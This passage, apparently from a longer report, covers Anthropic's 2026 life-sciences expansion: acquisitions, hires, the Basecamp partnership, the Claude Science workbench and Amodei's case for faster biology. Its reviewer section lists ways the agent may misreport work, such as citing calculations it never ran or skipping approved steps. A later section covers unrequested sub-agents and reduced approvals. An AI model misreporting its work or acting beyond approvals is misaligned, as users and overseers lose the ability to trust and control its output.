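Buntz calculated that the new shares diluted Anthropic's existing owners by roughly 0.1%, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Anthropic had bought small technical teams before. It acquired Bun for Claude Code in December 2025 and Vercept, which worked on AI that operates a computer, in February 2026.

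The purchase changed the kind of expertise Anthropic had. Until then it had mostly connected a general model to other people's scientific software, whereas Coefficient's founders knew how to build such software. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reported that Stanton's LinkedIn profile already listed him as Anthropic technical staff when the news came out. The team joined Kauderer-Abrams's group, so it is hard to tell from outside which of Anthropic's later results Coefficient contributed to.

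### Vas Narasimhan and John Jumper

Later in April, Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, as Tarre (2026) reported on April 15 in *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer to board*. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. In its announcement, Anthropic credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. No other board member had comparable experience of getting drugs through trials and regulatory approval.

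The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chose Narasimhan. Its task is to balance the company's commercial interests with its public purpose. His appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the seven-member board. Anthropic wrote in its October registration statement that the Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up that majority.

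Narasimhan's appointment is weak evidence of what Claude can do, because a director oversees the company and advises its managers but does not run its research. Anthropic sells AI to the drug industry and said in June that it would develop drugs itself, so it could one day compete with Novartis. That could create a conflict of interest for Narasimhan, who might have to stay out of some decisions, most likely those where his experience would be most useful.

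The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported on June 19 that Jumper was leaving Google's AI laboratory, and quoted a DeepMind spokesperson thanking him for his work. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributes the news to Jumper himself. At DeepMind, he co-created AlphaFold2, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Working out a shape by experiment could take years.

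DeepMind later dissolved the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to other work. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* explains that AlphaFold had largely done the job DeepMind built it for, and that researchers elsewhere were already extending it. Anthropic therefore gained a very accomplished scientist whom DeepMind no longer needed to finish AlphaFold.

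The hire also complicates Anthropic's earlier account of its plans. In February, Cool praised AlphaFold but told Goldman that Anthropic was instead putting AI into the everyday work of research teams. AlphaFold is a specialised model for one scientific problem, while Claude is a general model that can operate specialised ones. With Jumper and the Coefficient founders on its staff, Anthropic had people who could build both kinds. It may still prefer to use their knowledge to make Claude better at biology, which would fit Kauderer-Abrams's stated goal of making it "hands down the best model for everything in biology".

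### Basecamp Research and the Trillion Gene Atlas

Most specialised biology models learn from the same public data collections. Basecamp Research, a company in London and Cambridge, Massachusetts, collects its own data. Its teams take samples from places such as hot springs, deep-sea mud and polar ice, read the DNA in them and add the genes to a private database. In March 2026 the database had about 10 billion genes new to science, from a million newly discovered species. Basecamp trains a family of models called EDEN on it.

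Basecamp Research (2026) announced the Trillion Gene Atlas on March 18, with Anthropic as one of its partners. The project aims to make the collection a hundred times larger, with a trillion genes from more than 100 million species. Ultima Genomics and PacBio supply the DNA sequencing machines, and Nvidia supplies computing technology. Anthropic is to connect Claude to the Atlas and to EDEN so that a scientist could go from clinical data to designing a treatment in one workflow.

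The reason for collecting so much data is that evolution has already tested an enormous number of genes. Bacteria, for instance, have been making substances that kill other bacteria for billions of years, and a model trained on more examples may design better ones. Basecamp reported that EDEN's abilities rose steeply as its training data grew. Another hundredfold increase might continue the trend, but many of the new genes could be close relatives of those already in the training data.

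Basecamp expected to do more than twenty years of data gathering and analysis in less than two. In July it described the hundredfold growth as a goal for the next two years, so the Atlas was still a plan.

On July 1, Basecamp Research (2026) made two kinds of EDEN model available through Claude, including in Claude Science. One designs antibiotics, and the other identifies the proteins of a germ that are most likely to provoke a protective immune response, which helps vaccine developers choose targets. A scientist can describe the problem in ordinary language, and Claude runs the model and returns a shortlist.

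César de la Fuente's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested peptides (short chains of amino acids) designed by EDEN, the antibiotic model, and 97% of them were active against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list. In mice infected with a drug-resistant hospital bacterium, one of the peptides worked about as well as a last-line antibiotic.

These are good results for an early stage, but EDEN produced them, and Claude's contribution is to make the model easier to use. Many peptides that kill bacteria also harm human cells or break down quickly in the blood, so a high success rate in the laboratory does not mean that 97% of the designs could become drugs. It still takes years to find out whether a new antibiotic is successful, so the claim by Basecamp's chief executive, Glen Gowers, that researchers could now design successful antibiotics "in minutes, not years" applies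 at most to the design step.

Anthropic later also invested in Basecamp, joining Nvidia and the British government's AI fund in a $140 million funding round, Ingham (2026) reported on September 23 in *Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA*. *NVIDIA, Anthropic, Pharma Chiefs Invest in Basecamp Research* (Robinson, 2026) names André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, among the other investors. Anthropic now gains if Basecamp succeeds, which could bias what either company says about the other's models.

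### Drug companies as research partners

By the autumn, Anthropic was also working more closely with drug developers. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had used Claude since before the Coefficient purchase. In September it agreed to use Claude Science in developing drugs, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. Novo wants to become the world's "most AI-driven healthcare company".

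On October 27, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) named six organisations that the company's scientists had worked with. They were the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the smaller companies BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda and Generate Biomedicines, and The Column Group, an investment firm that backs biotech start-ups. Unlike the February announcements, this one followed several months of joint work. Anthropic had also begun programmes of its own, including some for rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. It acknowledged that Claude would have to improve before AI could fulfil its potential in medicine.

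## How Claude Science works

Claude Science is a desktop application in which Claude can carry out a whole data analysis, from finding the data to drawing the figures. Anthropic announced the beta on June 30, 2026, in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*. The application uses the same Claude models as Anthropic's other products, and Anthropic described it in an FAQ as "a public beta app, not a model" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude*).

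Claude Science added a working environment. With the October 2025 connectors, a biologist could look up an old experiment or a paper, but usually still had to install the analysis software, send large jobs to a cluster and remember which script had produced which figure. In Claude Science, Claude does these chores too. It writes and runs code, starts jobs on bigger machines and saves each result with a record of the steps behind it.

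### The coordinating agent and its tools

A user starts a session by describing a task in plain language. A general-purpose agent, which Anthropic calls the coordinating agent, chooses the tools, writes the code and runs it in a kernel, a live Python or R process that keeps data in memory between steps. Claude can therefore load a large table of gene activity once and answer several questions about it.

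The agent has more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics, protein structure and the computer analysis of chemical compounds. It can search UniProt for facts about a protein, the Protein Data Bank for its three-dimensional structure and ClinVar for variants linked to disease. A question about a single gene can involve several databases, each with its own format and query language. A laboratory can also save its own method as a skill for later sessions.

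These links need regular repair. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September release notes that it had removed connector tools that failed on every call, including lookups in ENCODE, a catalogue of DNA regions that control genes. In October it made five tools for the UCSC Genome Browser, a popular genome viewer, unavailable "for now".

For longer work, Claude may propose a plan first. The user can approve it or ask for changes, according to Anthropic's *Core concepts*. The coordinating agent can also hand independent parts of the work to other agents, which run in parallel. One might search for papers while another cleans the data. The user can open each agent's transcript but can't stop one agent without stopping the whole session.

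Users can also set up specialists, which Anthropic defines as named sets of skills, connectors and instructions. A protein laboratory might create one that always uses the laboratory's preferred structure software.

Jérôme Lecoq at the Allen Institute, for example, built about 20 skills for a system that writes long review articles. Some agents read thousands of papers and store each paper's central claim and main numerical result in a database. The system then outlines the review and assigns each section to its own agent, while other agents draw figures directly from the database. Every agent that writes has a partner that checks its accuracy and citations. The database is probably the most useful part because it lets a reader trace a number in the review to the paper it came from.

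In August, Anthropic changed sessions on Claude Opus 5 so that they produced "fewer unrequested analyses, figures, and sub-agents". Extra analyses use up a subscriber's allowance and make false positives more likely. If Claude compares two groups of patients in twenty ways, one comparison may well look significant by chance.

### What the reviewer checks

Claude Science has a second agent, the reviewer, that compares Claude's recent answers, the approved plan and the saved files with the record of the code that ran. The table draws on Anthropic's *The reviewer*.

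| Possible problem | Does the reviewer look for it? |
| --- | --- |
| Claude reports a calculation that it never ran | Yes |
| A number in the answer contradicts the file it came from | Yes |
| A reference links to a different article | Yes |
| The article exists but does not support the claim | Yes |
| Claude skipped a step of the approved plan | Yes |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method | Yes |
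| The method was a poor choice for the question | No |
| The code gives a different result when it runs again | No, because the reviewer does not rerun analyses |

The fourth check goes beyond what the PubMed connector offered, but the reviewer is still a language model and can misread a paper as the first agent did. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer reduces errors without eliminating them, but does not say what share it catches.

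When the reviewer finds a problem, a card showing the claim and the evidence appears in the conversation. Claude then either corrects the work or explains why the objection does not apply. The agent that made a mistake can therefore reject the criticism, so users should read the cards as well as the final answer. Users can add their own checks, such as whether every figure gives the number of animals, but they cannot weaken the built-in ones.

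Automatic review is on by default for Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers. It is off by default for Pro subscribers, whose results are not reviewed unless they change the setting or request a review. Reviews count towards the user's allowance, which may explain why the defaults differ.

### Artifacts and forked sessions

Anthropic calls any file that Claude saves to a project an artifact, whether it is a figure, a cleaned dataset, a notebook or a manuscript. Claude Science can display protein structures and stretches of genome directly, and users can pin comments to a figure. If someone asks for a logarithmic axis, Claude edits the code and redraws the figure.

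Every time Claude saves an artifact, the application keeps a new version with its history. Anthropic divides this history into five parts:

- the messages around the moment Claude saved the file
- a script that should reproduce the file
- a log of every command that ran
- the software environment, with the version of each installed package
- the reviewer's findings

The script is a tidied version of the work and can differ from the log. When it does, Anthropic advises users to trust the log. In a live session, a result can depend on a variable that Claude set earlier and later changed, and the script can easily leave out the earlier value.

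A user can also fork a session by copying it at some point and continuing in a different direction. A scientist might apply different cut-offs to the same data in two forks to see whether the conclusion holds in both. Forking also makes it easy to try several cut-offs and publish only the most attractive result. The original session remains on the scientist's computer, but a reader of the paper would not know about it unless the scientist mentioned it.

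### From a request to a figure

Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) gives the grouping of single cells by gene activity as one use of the application. Suppose a laboratory has data on 200,000 heart cells from healthy and injured mice, and wants to know which types of cell become more common after an injury. With approvals switched on for each step, the work might go like this:

1. The scientist describes the question and says which folder holds the data. A card asks for permission to read the folder.
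2. Claude proposes a plan to remove damaged cells, group the rest by gene activity, name the groups and compare the two sets of mice. The scientist approves it.
3. Claude loads the data and removes the damaged cells, much as the first life sciences skill did in 2025.
4. The grouping needs more memory than the laptop has. Claude writes a job for the laboratory's cluster, and a second card shows the script. After the scientist approves, the application sends the job and later collects the results.
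5. Claude looks up the most active genes in each group and labels the groups as heart muscle, immune cells and so on.
6. It draws a figure, saves it with its history and writes a summary.
7. The reviewer notices that the summary says immune cells doubled, while the table shows a rise of 60%. Claude corrects the summary.
8. The scientist forks the session at step 3 and repeats the analysis with a looser definition of a damaged cell.

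The application saves scientists the time spent converting files, installing packages and waiting to see whether a cluster job has failed. They still have to judge steps 3 and 5 and think of step 8.

### Where the computation runs

Claude always runs on Anthropic's service, but the code it writes can run on the user's computer. *Connecting Compute To Claude Science*, by the scientific computing consulting firm BioTeam, identifies three ways to run that code on other machines.

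| Place | How it works | What to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's computer | Code runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the internet | The computer may be too small for the job |
| A workstation or cluster | Claude Science connects over SSH, a standard for secure remote login | Jobs run outside the sandbox |
| Modal, a cloud computing company | Jobs run on rented machines through the user's own account | Modal charges by the second |
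| A server for a scientific model | Claude sends a request, such as a protein sequence, and gets a prediction back | The data may go to another company |

Claude Science can submit jobs to research clusters through Slurm, a common program that decides whose job runs next, but not through alternatives such as PBS, according to Anthropic's *Remote compute clusters*. By default it stops a remote job after 30 minutes, so the user has to tell Claude in advance if a job will take longer. Output files above about 100 megabytes stay on the cluster.

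Modal is useful to a laboratory without a cluster, but it can become expensive. Anthropic's *Compute providers* warns that there is no spending limit and that jobs keep running after the user closes the application. The default settings allow ten jobs at once, each for up to 12 hours, so one batch could use 120 machine-hours overnight. The approval card shows the machine type and the maximum time Modal can bill.

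A laboratory can also install the whole application on a Linux server next to its data and use it through a browser. This is often better when a dataset is too large to copy to a laptop.

### Permissions and the sandbox

At launch, users had to approve each new folder, internet host and remote job. They could give permission for a single use, a conversation, a project or everything, and could withdraw standing permissions later. On October 21 Anthropic turned on "auto mode" by default wherever it was available. It lets Claude run code and call connectors without asking about every step. Companies and universities can decide whether their members may use it.

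The change makes long unattended sessions more practical. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps in an hour probably stop reading the cards anyway. Long sessions were already possible. In the first days after the launch, Stephen Turner reported in *Test Driving Claude Science* that one worked for a couple of hours without intervention. With fewer approvals, though, safety depends more on the sandbox.

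By default, the sandbox blocks most internet connections and lets code write only to approved folders and a few folders of its own. It is also meant to keep code from reading the rest of the user's home directory, but Anthropic warns users not to rely on it alone to protect sensitive files. Code in one project can read artifacts from every other project, which matters to a consultant who keeps two drug companies' data on the same laptop.

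Jobs on a cluster run without this protection and with the user's own access rights, so a bad script could overwrite anything the user can change. Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* offers researchers in Prague a choice between a sandboxed version and an unsandboxed one that can use the cluster's own tools. The university tells users of the unsandboxed version to treat it as "an agent acting as you".

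### What stays in the laboratory

Anthropic said at the launch that large or sensitive datasets "never have to leave" the machines that hold them. Whole files can stay there, but whatever Claude reads to answer a question goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* lists what is sent: the user's messages, the contents of files Claude has read, code, the output of commands, images and results from connectors.

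In the heart example, the full table of 200,000 cells could stay on the cluster while Claude received the column names and a summary of each group. But programmers often print the first few rows of a file to check its format. If those rows held patients' names instead of measurements from mice, the names would go to Anthropic too.

For this reason, the legal limits matter more than where the files are stored. Anthropic tells customers to keep protected health information out of Claude Science because its HIPAA contract does not cover the application. This is a big difference from Claude for Healthcare. A hospital laboratory can still use Claude Science on data it has properly de-identified.

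Drug companies have a different concern, which is keeping unpublished work secret. Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on Team and Enterprise customers' content unless they opt in. For Pro and Max subscribers, this depends on their privacy settings. Anthropic keeps records of requests to Claude, for 30 days with certain models and longer if its safety systems flag the content. It does not offer "zero data retention" for Claude Science, as it does for some Claude Code customers, and companies cannot run Claude Science's models in their own cloud accounts. They therefore cannot use the application for research whose data must not be stored elsewhere.

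Data that users send to Modal or to a scientific model goes directly to the provider, under the provider's own terms. Until September, a user's saved passwords and access keys were present in every piece of code that Claude ran. Claude now has to ask for them, and the user has to agree.

### Evo 2, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3

Claude can discuss a protein's shape, but specialised models are much better at predicting it. Claude Science can call these models through BioNeMo, Nvidia's collection of biology software. Nvidia supplies skills with instructions for preparing each model's input and reading its output. Anthropic named three of the models at the launch.

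Evo 2 works on DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. It learned from the genomes of a very wide range of organisms by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can therefore estimate how probable any sequence is. To judge a mutation, a researcher can compare the two versions:

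score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means that the mutated sequence looks unlike those evolution has tended to preserve, so the mutation may be harmful. Evo 2 can also generate new DNA sequences.

OpenFold3 is an openly available model that predicts molecular structures. Its design is based on AlphaFold3, a later version of the system that John Jumper helped create. A user supplies a protein's sequence and, if needed, the sequence of the DNA or RNA it touches or the formula of a small molecule. The model returns a position for each atom and a confidence estimate.

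Boltz-2, from researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion, predicts the same kind of structures. It also estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein, which chemists can use to decide which compounds to make first.

A scientist studying an inherited disease might ask Claude to use all three models. Claude could use Evo 2 to rank fifty mutations in a gene, OpenFold3 to predict the structure of the normal protein, and then Boltz-2 to rank a thousand compounds that might attach to it. Each model needs a different input format, so Claude would convert the results of one step into the input for the next.

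Claude can make mistakes when it uses one model's results with another. Many genes produce several versions of a protein, and if Claude picks the wrong one, OpenFold3 will still return a structure and may give it a high confidence score. Structure models also tend to predict almost the same shape for a protein with and without a harmful mutation, so an unchanged prediction is poor evidence that a mutation is harmless.

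To use the BioNeMo link, the user has to import Nvidia's skills, add an Nvidia access key and choose where the model will run, although Anthropic describes the link as native. The model can run on Nvidia's servers or on the laboratory's own machine if that has a suitable Nvidia processor. Running it on the laboratory's machine keeps the input away from Nvidia, though Claude still reads the results it needs. Anthropic offers the link on macOS and Linux but not on Windows.

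### Can other people reproduce the results?

In Anthropic's interviews with researchers in several fields, 79% named trust and reliability as their biggest barrier to using AI. Anthropic addresses this concern mainly through the history behind each artifact. At launch, it described these artifacts as "fully reproducible", but its *Claude Science (beta)* makes the weaker claim that results are "designed to be reproducible".

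The history is an improvement on common practice. Many published analyses come without working code, or with code that fails because a package has since changed. A scientist can download the script or notebook from Claude Science, see the exact version of every package, and give both to a colleague, who can then run the analysis without Claude. This matters because Claude might write different code if asked the same question again.

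The record has had gaps, however, some of which appear in Anthropic's list of fixes. Until September 22, the script that users downloaded for some artifacts left out the code that had made them. In October Anthropic extended the list of input files for artifacts that drew on many files, so earlier lists were probably incomplete. The application may keep only the latest version of very large files that Claude saves repeatedly, in which case nobody can check an older result against the data it used.

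Sharing a complete session is also difficult. According to Anthropic's *Multiple computers*, a user's work is stored only on their own computer, and users cannot load an exported session into Claude Science on another machine. A colleague can receive the code and data, but not a working copy of the conversation with all its forks.

Outside databases change as well. A script that retrieves every known variant of a gene may return a longer list a year later. Anthropic addressed this for one connector, BioMart, by taking its data from a fixed June 2026 archive. For other sources, scientists should save a copy of the data with their code.

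Even a perfect record would not show whether the analysis was right. In the heart example, Claude might set a mitochondrial limit of 5%, which can suit blood but would remove healthy muscle cells here. Immune cells would then make up a larger share of the remaining cells. If the filter removed more muscle cells from the injured hearts, the injury would seem to have attracted more immune cells than it did.

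Anyone could rerun this analysis and get the same wrong answer. The reviewer would probably not object, because the summary would match the record and the reviewer does not check whether the method suited the question. An expert who opened the code would see the 5% limit and could question it. The stored code therefore makes such mistakes much easier to find, provided someone with the right knowledge reads it.

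### Plans, credits and free seats

Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscriptions include Claude Science at no extra charge, but the Free plan does not. On ordinary Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator has to switch it on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science*, the product shares its usage limits with the customer's other Claude products. One limit resets every five hours and another every week, so a laboratory that uses Claude Code heavily will have less left for its analyses. Customers can pay to continue past a limit, and they pay Modal and similar services separately.

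With the launch, Anthropic offered to support up to 50 research projects with up to $30,000 in credits each, or at most $1.5 million in total. Modal added up to $2,000 of computing for some of them. Applications closed on July 15, and the projects were to run from September 1 to December 1. The AI for Science grants of 2025 had offered up to $20,000 over six months, so a full grant was worth about three times as much per month under the new program.

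On August 27 Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists on a special one-year Team plan. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit research institution has to apply and can then add the other members. If each head added 25 members, the maximum according to the University of Rhode Island, 10,000 seats would fill fewer than 400 laboratories. Anthropic planned to extend the programme well beyond the first 10,000 seats.

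Anthropic also raised the maximum credit to $50,000 per project and invited applications from fields outside biology. A small laboratory will probably benefit more from the free seats, because they require no research proposal and come with Claude Science switched on. Biologists and chemists on the plan could use only Opus-class models, because Anthropic blocked professional biology questions on the more capable Fable models.

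### Changes by December 2026

Anthropic updated Claude Science every few days during the autumn. The application ran only on macOS and Linux at first, but by mid-September it also ran on Windows. From October 2, it could automatically send a message to a different model if safety filters flagged the message for its life sciences content. Many of the other updates strengthened the sandbox, which was sensible because auto mode, once it arrived, let Claude do a lot without asking.

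In the largest change, Claude Science is moving from its separate desktop app into Claude, according to a notice in Anthropic's *Run on a remote Linux server*. Anthropic no longer offers the app for download and plans to remove access to it "soon". In September it had already merged its chat product with Cowork, an agent for office tasks (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*).

A single application would be easier for new users to find. But existing users have to move their projects, and the only complete copy of their work may be on their own computers. Laboratories that chose the desktop app to keep their files local should check where the new version stores them before switching.

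## Anthropic's case: faster science as its mission, and learning by doing it

Anthropic gives two main reasons for building these products and doing its own biology research. It considers speeding up science part of its public mission, and it believes it has to do research itself to build good tools for researchers.

### From the charter to biology

Anthropic's charter does not mention science, so the connection between science and its mission comes from the company's other statements. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic wrote that it was building tools to help researchers make discoveries, and that it eventually wanted AI models to make them "autonomously". In a September 2026 Reuters interview, printed in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), Kauderer-Abrams said that the life sciences offered "by far" the biggest opportunity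 for AI to benefit the world. They were already one of Anthropic's largest areas of investment in staff and resources.

Anthropic's charter gives it a special reason to hire biologists only if AI can do more good in biology than in fields such as education or energy. Dario Amodei had argued for biology at length in 2024. He also has a personal reason, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

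### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He compared such an AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expected it to do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The 5 to 10 years start only when it arrives, so nobody can test the prediction on a product like Claude Science.

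Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that scientists turned into a way to edit genes.

He then argues that more intelligence could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Others began as small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Most of these discoveries don't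 depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

This is a good argument, but the examples also fit other explanations. Scientists who make one famous discovery get better laboratories, more money and stronger students, which help them make the next one. Part of the CRISPR delay was also a wait for data, because researchers needed many sequenced genomes to see that pieces of virus DNA sat between the repeats, and even a cleverer scientist in 1990 would have had very little data to work with.

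The essay makes sense of Anthropic's tenfold goal, because Amodei means ten times as many discoveries per year. Ten teams working in parallel can produce ten times as much even if each takes as long as before, whereas making each drug in a tenth of the time looks impossible. But patients still have to wait for the whole process. If a drug still took 8.5 years from early research to approval, only drugs started in the first 18 months would reach patients within a decade. Amodei therefore needs faster trials as well as more discoveries.

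Anthropic's first products also had a more limited role than the AI described in the essay. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Jonah Cool had linked the "compressed 21st century", Amodei's name for his prediction, to agents that take over routine analysis. Amodei had written that he was *not* talking about AI as merely a tool to analyse data, and he called this the most common misconception about his view. His argument for a tenfold gain depends on AI that also comes up with ideas and directs the experiments.

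### The limits Amodei grants

Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days. Borrowing from economics, he argues that more intelligence does little for a laboratory waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He sees several such limits in biology.

| Limit | Example | What Amodei hopes AI could do |
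| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the physical world | Cells can take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months | Run many experiments at once; replace some animal tests with better cell models |
| Poor data | A protein measurement may not show which type of cell the protein came from | Invent better ways to measure |
| Complexity | Changing one part of human metabolism affects many others | Discover tools that change one thing precisely |
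| People and rules | Clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy | Develop drugs with larger effects; help improve the trial system |
| Laws of physics | Nobody can get round them | Nothing |

He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time. He was very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because scientists have to repeat some experiments a minimum number of times however clever they are. He called his predictions guesses and wrote that they "could very easily be wrong". At Anthropic's science event on June 30, 2026, he called biology a "super messy evolved system" and said that he was optimistic but couldn't be confident (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*).

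Amodei's argument about trials is the most important for patients. He thinks much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, since a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. A standard rule of thumb shows how much this matters. To compare a drug with a placebo, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 requires about 400 patients in each group, and an effect of 0.8 only 25. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which by his count took nine months to approve and could have taken about two. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

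He is right that better drugs need smaller trials, but a smaller trial isn't always much shorter. During the pandemic, enough volunteers caught the virus within months to show that the vaccines worked. Alzheimer's disease gets worse over years, so researchers have to wait to see whether a drug slows it, even if the drug works very well. They also need many patients to find a rare side effect.

Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board, gave a lower estimate at the June event, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He said a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval, and that AI could sharply cut the roughly 40% of that time spent gathering information and running operations. The rest is spent waiting for biological processes in animals and people, and he did not expect it to shrink much. The total could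 then fall to seven or eight years. He also thought the share of candidates that succeed could rise from 8% to 16%.

Narasimhan was talking about new models and tools, while Amodei had a much more capable AI in mind, so both estimates can be right. But they disagree about how much the waiting can be shortened. Amodei hopes that larger effects and better cell models will shorten it a lot. If Narasimhan is right, companies would get twice as many approvals from the same number of candidates, several years sooner. That would be a huge improvement, but much less than a century of medical progress in ten years.

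### What Anthropic tells investors

In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic made a similar case to potential investors. It wrote that AI would "profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, "potentially" curing cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). The list is close to the one in Amodei's essay. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei imagined the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the end of most cancers.

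The passage gives no deadline, unlike the essay. In a video for investors in November, Amodei promised the elimination of cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. The prospectus may be more cautious because companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus. The sentence is also about AI in general, so it could come true through another company's models, and Anthropic's shareholders might then gain nothing from it.

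Anthropic supported the forecast with one result of its own, a "molecular machine" found with Claude that might become a gene-editing tool. This is presumably the enzyme system Anthropic had announced in September, whose function was still unknown.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as an attempt to claim a big mission while sounding like a normal company. He saw the core business plan as using AI to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic expects to build better models first and then use them for medicine.

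Anthropic acknowledged that spreading AI's benefits and preventing its harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Its voting structure gives it some protection from those incentives. According to Anthropic, its co-founders own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders to stop an unprofitable research programme, though the arrangement doesn't oblige the founders to continue one.

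### Drugs for neglected diseases

Anthropic announced its own drug discovery programme at the June event. It would look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and do only the early, preclinical work. The Decoder reports two reasons for the programme: it fitted the company's mission, and first-hand experience would help Anthropic build better models and tools. Kauderer-Abrams put the second reason ahead of the first, and Noqta quotes him as saying that Anthropic was doing this "first and foremost" to build the right tools for the industry.

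In global health, "neglected" usually describes infections that mainly affect poor people, such as sleeping sickness. Anthropic used the word more broadly for diseases without an attractive market. It gave no examples in the Reuters interview in September, and the muscular dystrophies it mentioned in October are rare genetic diseases. Drugs for rare diseases can be profitable, since some sell for more than a million dollars per patient, but many of these diseases have too few patients to make a drug profitable even at that price.

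AI could help most with diseases like these. A drug company has to earn back the cost of its research, including failed projects. If AI makes early research much cheaper, some diseases with few patients become worth studying. Anthropic said in June that Claude had analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 for computational screening. Few human teams would have time to consider that many at once. But the saving is in the cheapest part of the process, and each of the 32 would still need laboratory work, animal tests and trials.

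The choice of diseases was also commercially convenient, because a programme in cancer or obesity would have made Anthropic a direct competitor of the companies it was selling to. The speakers listed on the event page, Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026), included the chief executives of Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb and the head of research at Genentech.

Kauderer-Abrams did not say what would happen to a promising candidate. Buntz concluded that Anthropic was not really a drug developer and was trying to look like one to its customers. That conclusion is a little harsh, since many small biotech companies stop at the preclinical stage and license their candidates to larger ones. But the small companies usually pick diseases for which a larger company will want the drug.

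*Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might license its discoveries too, because it had told Reuters that it was not competing with drug companies. Licensing could be difficult for a neglected disease. A company that thought the disease unprofitable might take a candidate that someone else had paid to develop, but it would still have to pay for the trials, usually the most expensive part. A charity or a government might have to pay instead, and if nobody does, the programme could meet its own goals without treating any patients.

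### What the programme could prove

The programme could teach Anthropic things it wouldn't learn from customers. Drug companies have good reason to hide their failed projects from a supplier, especially one that also works with their rivals. In its own programme, Anthropic can see every failure and trace it to the step where Claude went wrong. It also has to deal with the consequences of a bad choice of target for months, which teaches it more than a low benchmark score would.

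Anthropic compares this with programming. Zubair Jandali, who leads its sales to healthcare and life sciences companies, said in June that the scientific method is a loop, much like the ones coding agents now work in, and that Claude could "run the work". Anthropic's programmers use Claude Code and can notice a fault within minutes. Its drug researchers may have to wait months to learn that a molecule is toxic, so they will learn much more slowly from using Claude.

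It will be harder for the programme to show outsiders that Claude speeds up drug development, because they would need to know how long a similar team would have taken without Claude. Anthropic has hired some very good scientists, including the founders of Coefficient Bio, and these scientists might have done well with ordinary tools.

Success with a rare genetic disease may not carry over to common diseases either. Narasimhan called choosing the right target the biggest remaining challenge. For many inherited diseases, researchers already know which faulty gene is responsible, so they have a good idea where to start. Researchers have argued about the cause of Alzheimer's for decades.

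Even a complete record of trials would be hard to interpret with only a few drugs. If ten candidates entered trials at Narasimhan's current success rate of 8%, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. If AI doubled the rate to 16%, the chance would still be about 17%. Either a run of failures or a single approval would therefore be weak evidence of whether Claude helps. Anthropic could produce better evidence sooner by publishing the time and cost of each preclinical step, including for the projects it abandons.

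### The laboratory

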